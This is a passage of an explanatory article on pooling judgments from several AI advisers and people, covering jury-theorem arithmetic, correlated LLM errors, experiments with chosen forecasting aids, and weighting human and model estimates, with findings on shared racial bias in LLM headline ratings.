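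*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* helps explain why a fourth and fifth adviser might not help. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the probability that at least two of them end up on each side is

1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q)

Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will split three to two 44% of the time. Such a split is weak evidence because two of the majority's votes cancel the minority's two, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. In the experiment, people's accuracy didn't improve in any task when the AIs split three to two.

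As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. Which happens faster depends on whether each member's accuracy, p, is above 0.8. For a panel of K members, the chance of a wrong or tied vote shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ, where q = 1 − p, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pᴷ. These rates are equal when p = 4q, which gives p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. Even 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time will visibly split on 61% of questions, while their majority is almost never wrong.

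Disagreement among AI advisers is normal and doesn't mean the panel has failed. Too little disagreement can be more worrying. Advisers that agree more often than their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would predict probably share errors, so their unanimity deserves less trust.

Using models from different companies doesn't make their judgments independent, since companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, had 18 LLMs from seven developers judge whether news headlines were genuine. They used Yule's Q to measure how strongly pairs of judges tended to be right and wrong on the same headlines. Q is 0 when the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when at least one of them is never right when the other is wrong. The average was 0.855 for pairs of LLMs and 0.387 for pairs of people. A group would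 do better to choose models whose past mistakes differ than to choose models from different companies.

### Letting members choose their aids can help

A group can also offer several sources of help and let each member pick. Atwell and Twyman tested this in December 2021 by asking people to predict the US inflation rate for November, which turned out to be 6.8%. Participants could see a Federal Reserve statement, a graph from a forecasting model, or price trends for items such as food and energy.

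| Inflation experiment | Average prediction | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.1% | 2.75 |
| One randomly assigned aid | 8.7% | 3.47 |
| One aid of their choice | 8.0% | 1.38 |
| As many aids as they liked | 7.8% | 1.01 |

The Federal Reserve statement led to by far the most accurate predictions, but only 18% of those who could choose one aid picked it. Giving it to everyone would have worked better than offering a choice, if the organizers had known in advance which aid was best. More than half chose the forecasting model, and they used it better than people who received it at random. Their average prediction was 0.7 points too high, compared with 1.3 points for the people who received it at random.

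In the other experiment, the crowd benefited from an aid that made its users' own estimates worse. Participants estimated the number of candies in a bowl that held 488. Those who chose a picture with a ruler guessed 311 on average, while those who chose information about volumes guessed 578. The low guesses offset the high ones, so the crowd would have done worse if nobody had used the ruler.

These aids were not AI models, and they erred in different directions. Choosing among LLMs would help less if they all tend to overrate the same candidates. A hiring panel might get more variety by having one member consult an LLM, another phone the references and a third examine a work sample.

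### Less accurate people can still improve a model's answer

Human judgments can be worth collecting even when every person is less accurate than the model. The following made-up results for 100 headlines are close to the average accuracy and Q values that Abels and Lenaerts found:

| | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 35 |
| Only one right | 20 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 25 |
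| Each one's accuracy | 65% | 55% |
| Yule's Q | 0.86 | 0.37 |

Each model is right more often than each person, but the two models are both wrong as often as the two people are. So the second person corrects a larger share of the first person's mistakes than the second model does of the first model's.

The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. Suppose a model's squared error is 25 on average. Averaging its estimates with those of an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.9 lowers the error only to 23.75. Combining the first model with a person whose squared error is 100, but whose errors are unrelated to the model's, lowers it to 20 if the person's estimate gets one fifth of the weight. A simple average of the two would have a squared error of 31.25, worse than the model alone.

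Abels and Lenaerts found that weights mattered in practice too. They formed groups of eight from LLMs, people or both. The people had judged the same headlines in an earlier study, which had created false headlines by swapping groups, such as men and women. The researchers combined the judgments either by simple averaging or with weights that they learned separately for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender:

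| Group of eight | Accuracy with a simple average | Accuracy with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen LLMs | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen LLMs | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| LLMs with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and the best-scoring LLMs | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With simple averaging, adding people to randomly chosen LLMs slightly lowered accuracy, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion that mixed groups did better under both methods. With learned weights, both kinds of mixed group beat groups of only people or only LLMs. Groups of people alone also beat the randomly chosen LLMs, although the average person was right only 55% of the time.

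Combining people with LLMs also reduced bias. Nearly all the LLMs rated genuine good news about white people as more believable than genuine good news about African Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.24 in a simple average of LLMs and 0.21 when people were included. It fell to 0.04 when the researchers combined people and the best-scoring LLMs using learned weights, which could favor the less biased judges. A simple average couldn't remove the bias because nearly all the judges shared it.

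These results come from one set of headlines and from models that are now old. With better models, people have less to correct. If the model's squared error were 1 instead of 25, the best weight for the person's judgment in the earlier example would be only 1%, and including it would barely improve the result. People's judgments also keep their value only if formed without the model, so an organization would have to keep paying for work that looks worse than the model's.

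Learning the weights also requires many past questions with known answers, which a hiring panel rarely has. The panel could instead give half the weight to the average of its members' first ratings and half to the LLM's rating. In the shared-adviser model with three members and an AI whose typical error is 5, this rule gives a squared error of 15.6, close to the minimum of 15.0. But if the AI's typical error were 15, the rule would raise the squared error to 65.6, from 37.3 without the AI. The panel would therefore need some evidence that the LLM is good at judging candidates.
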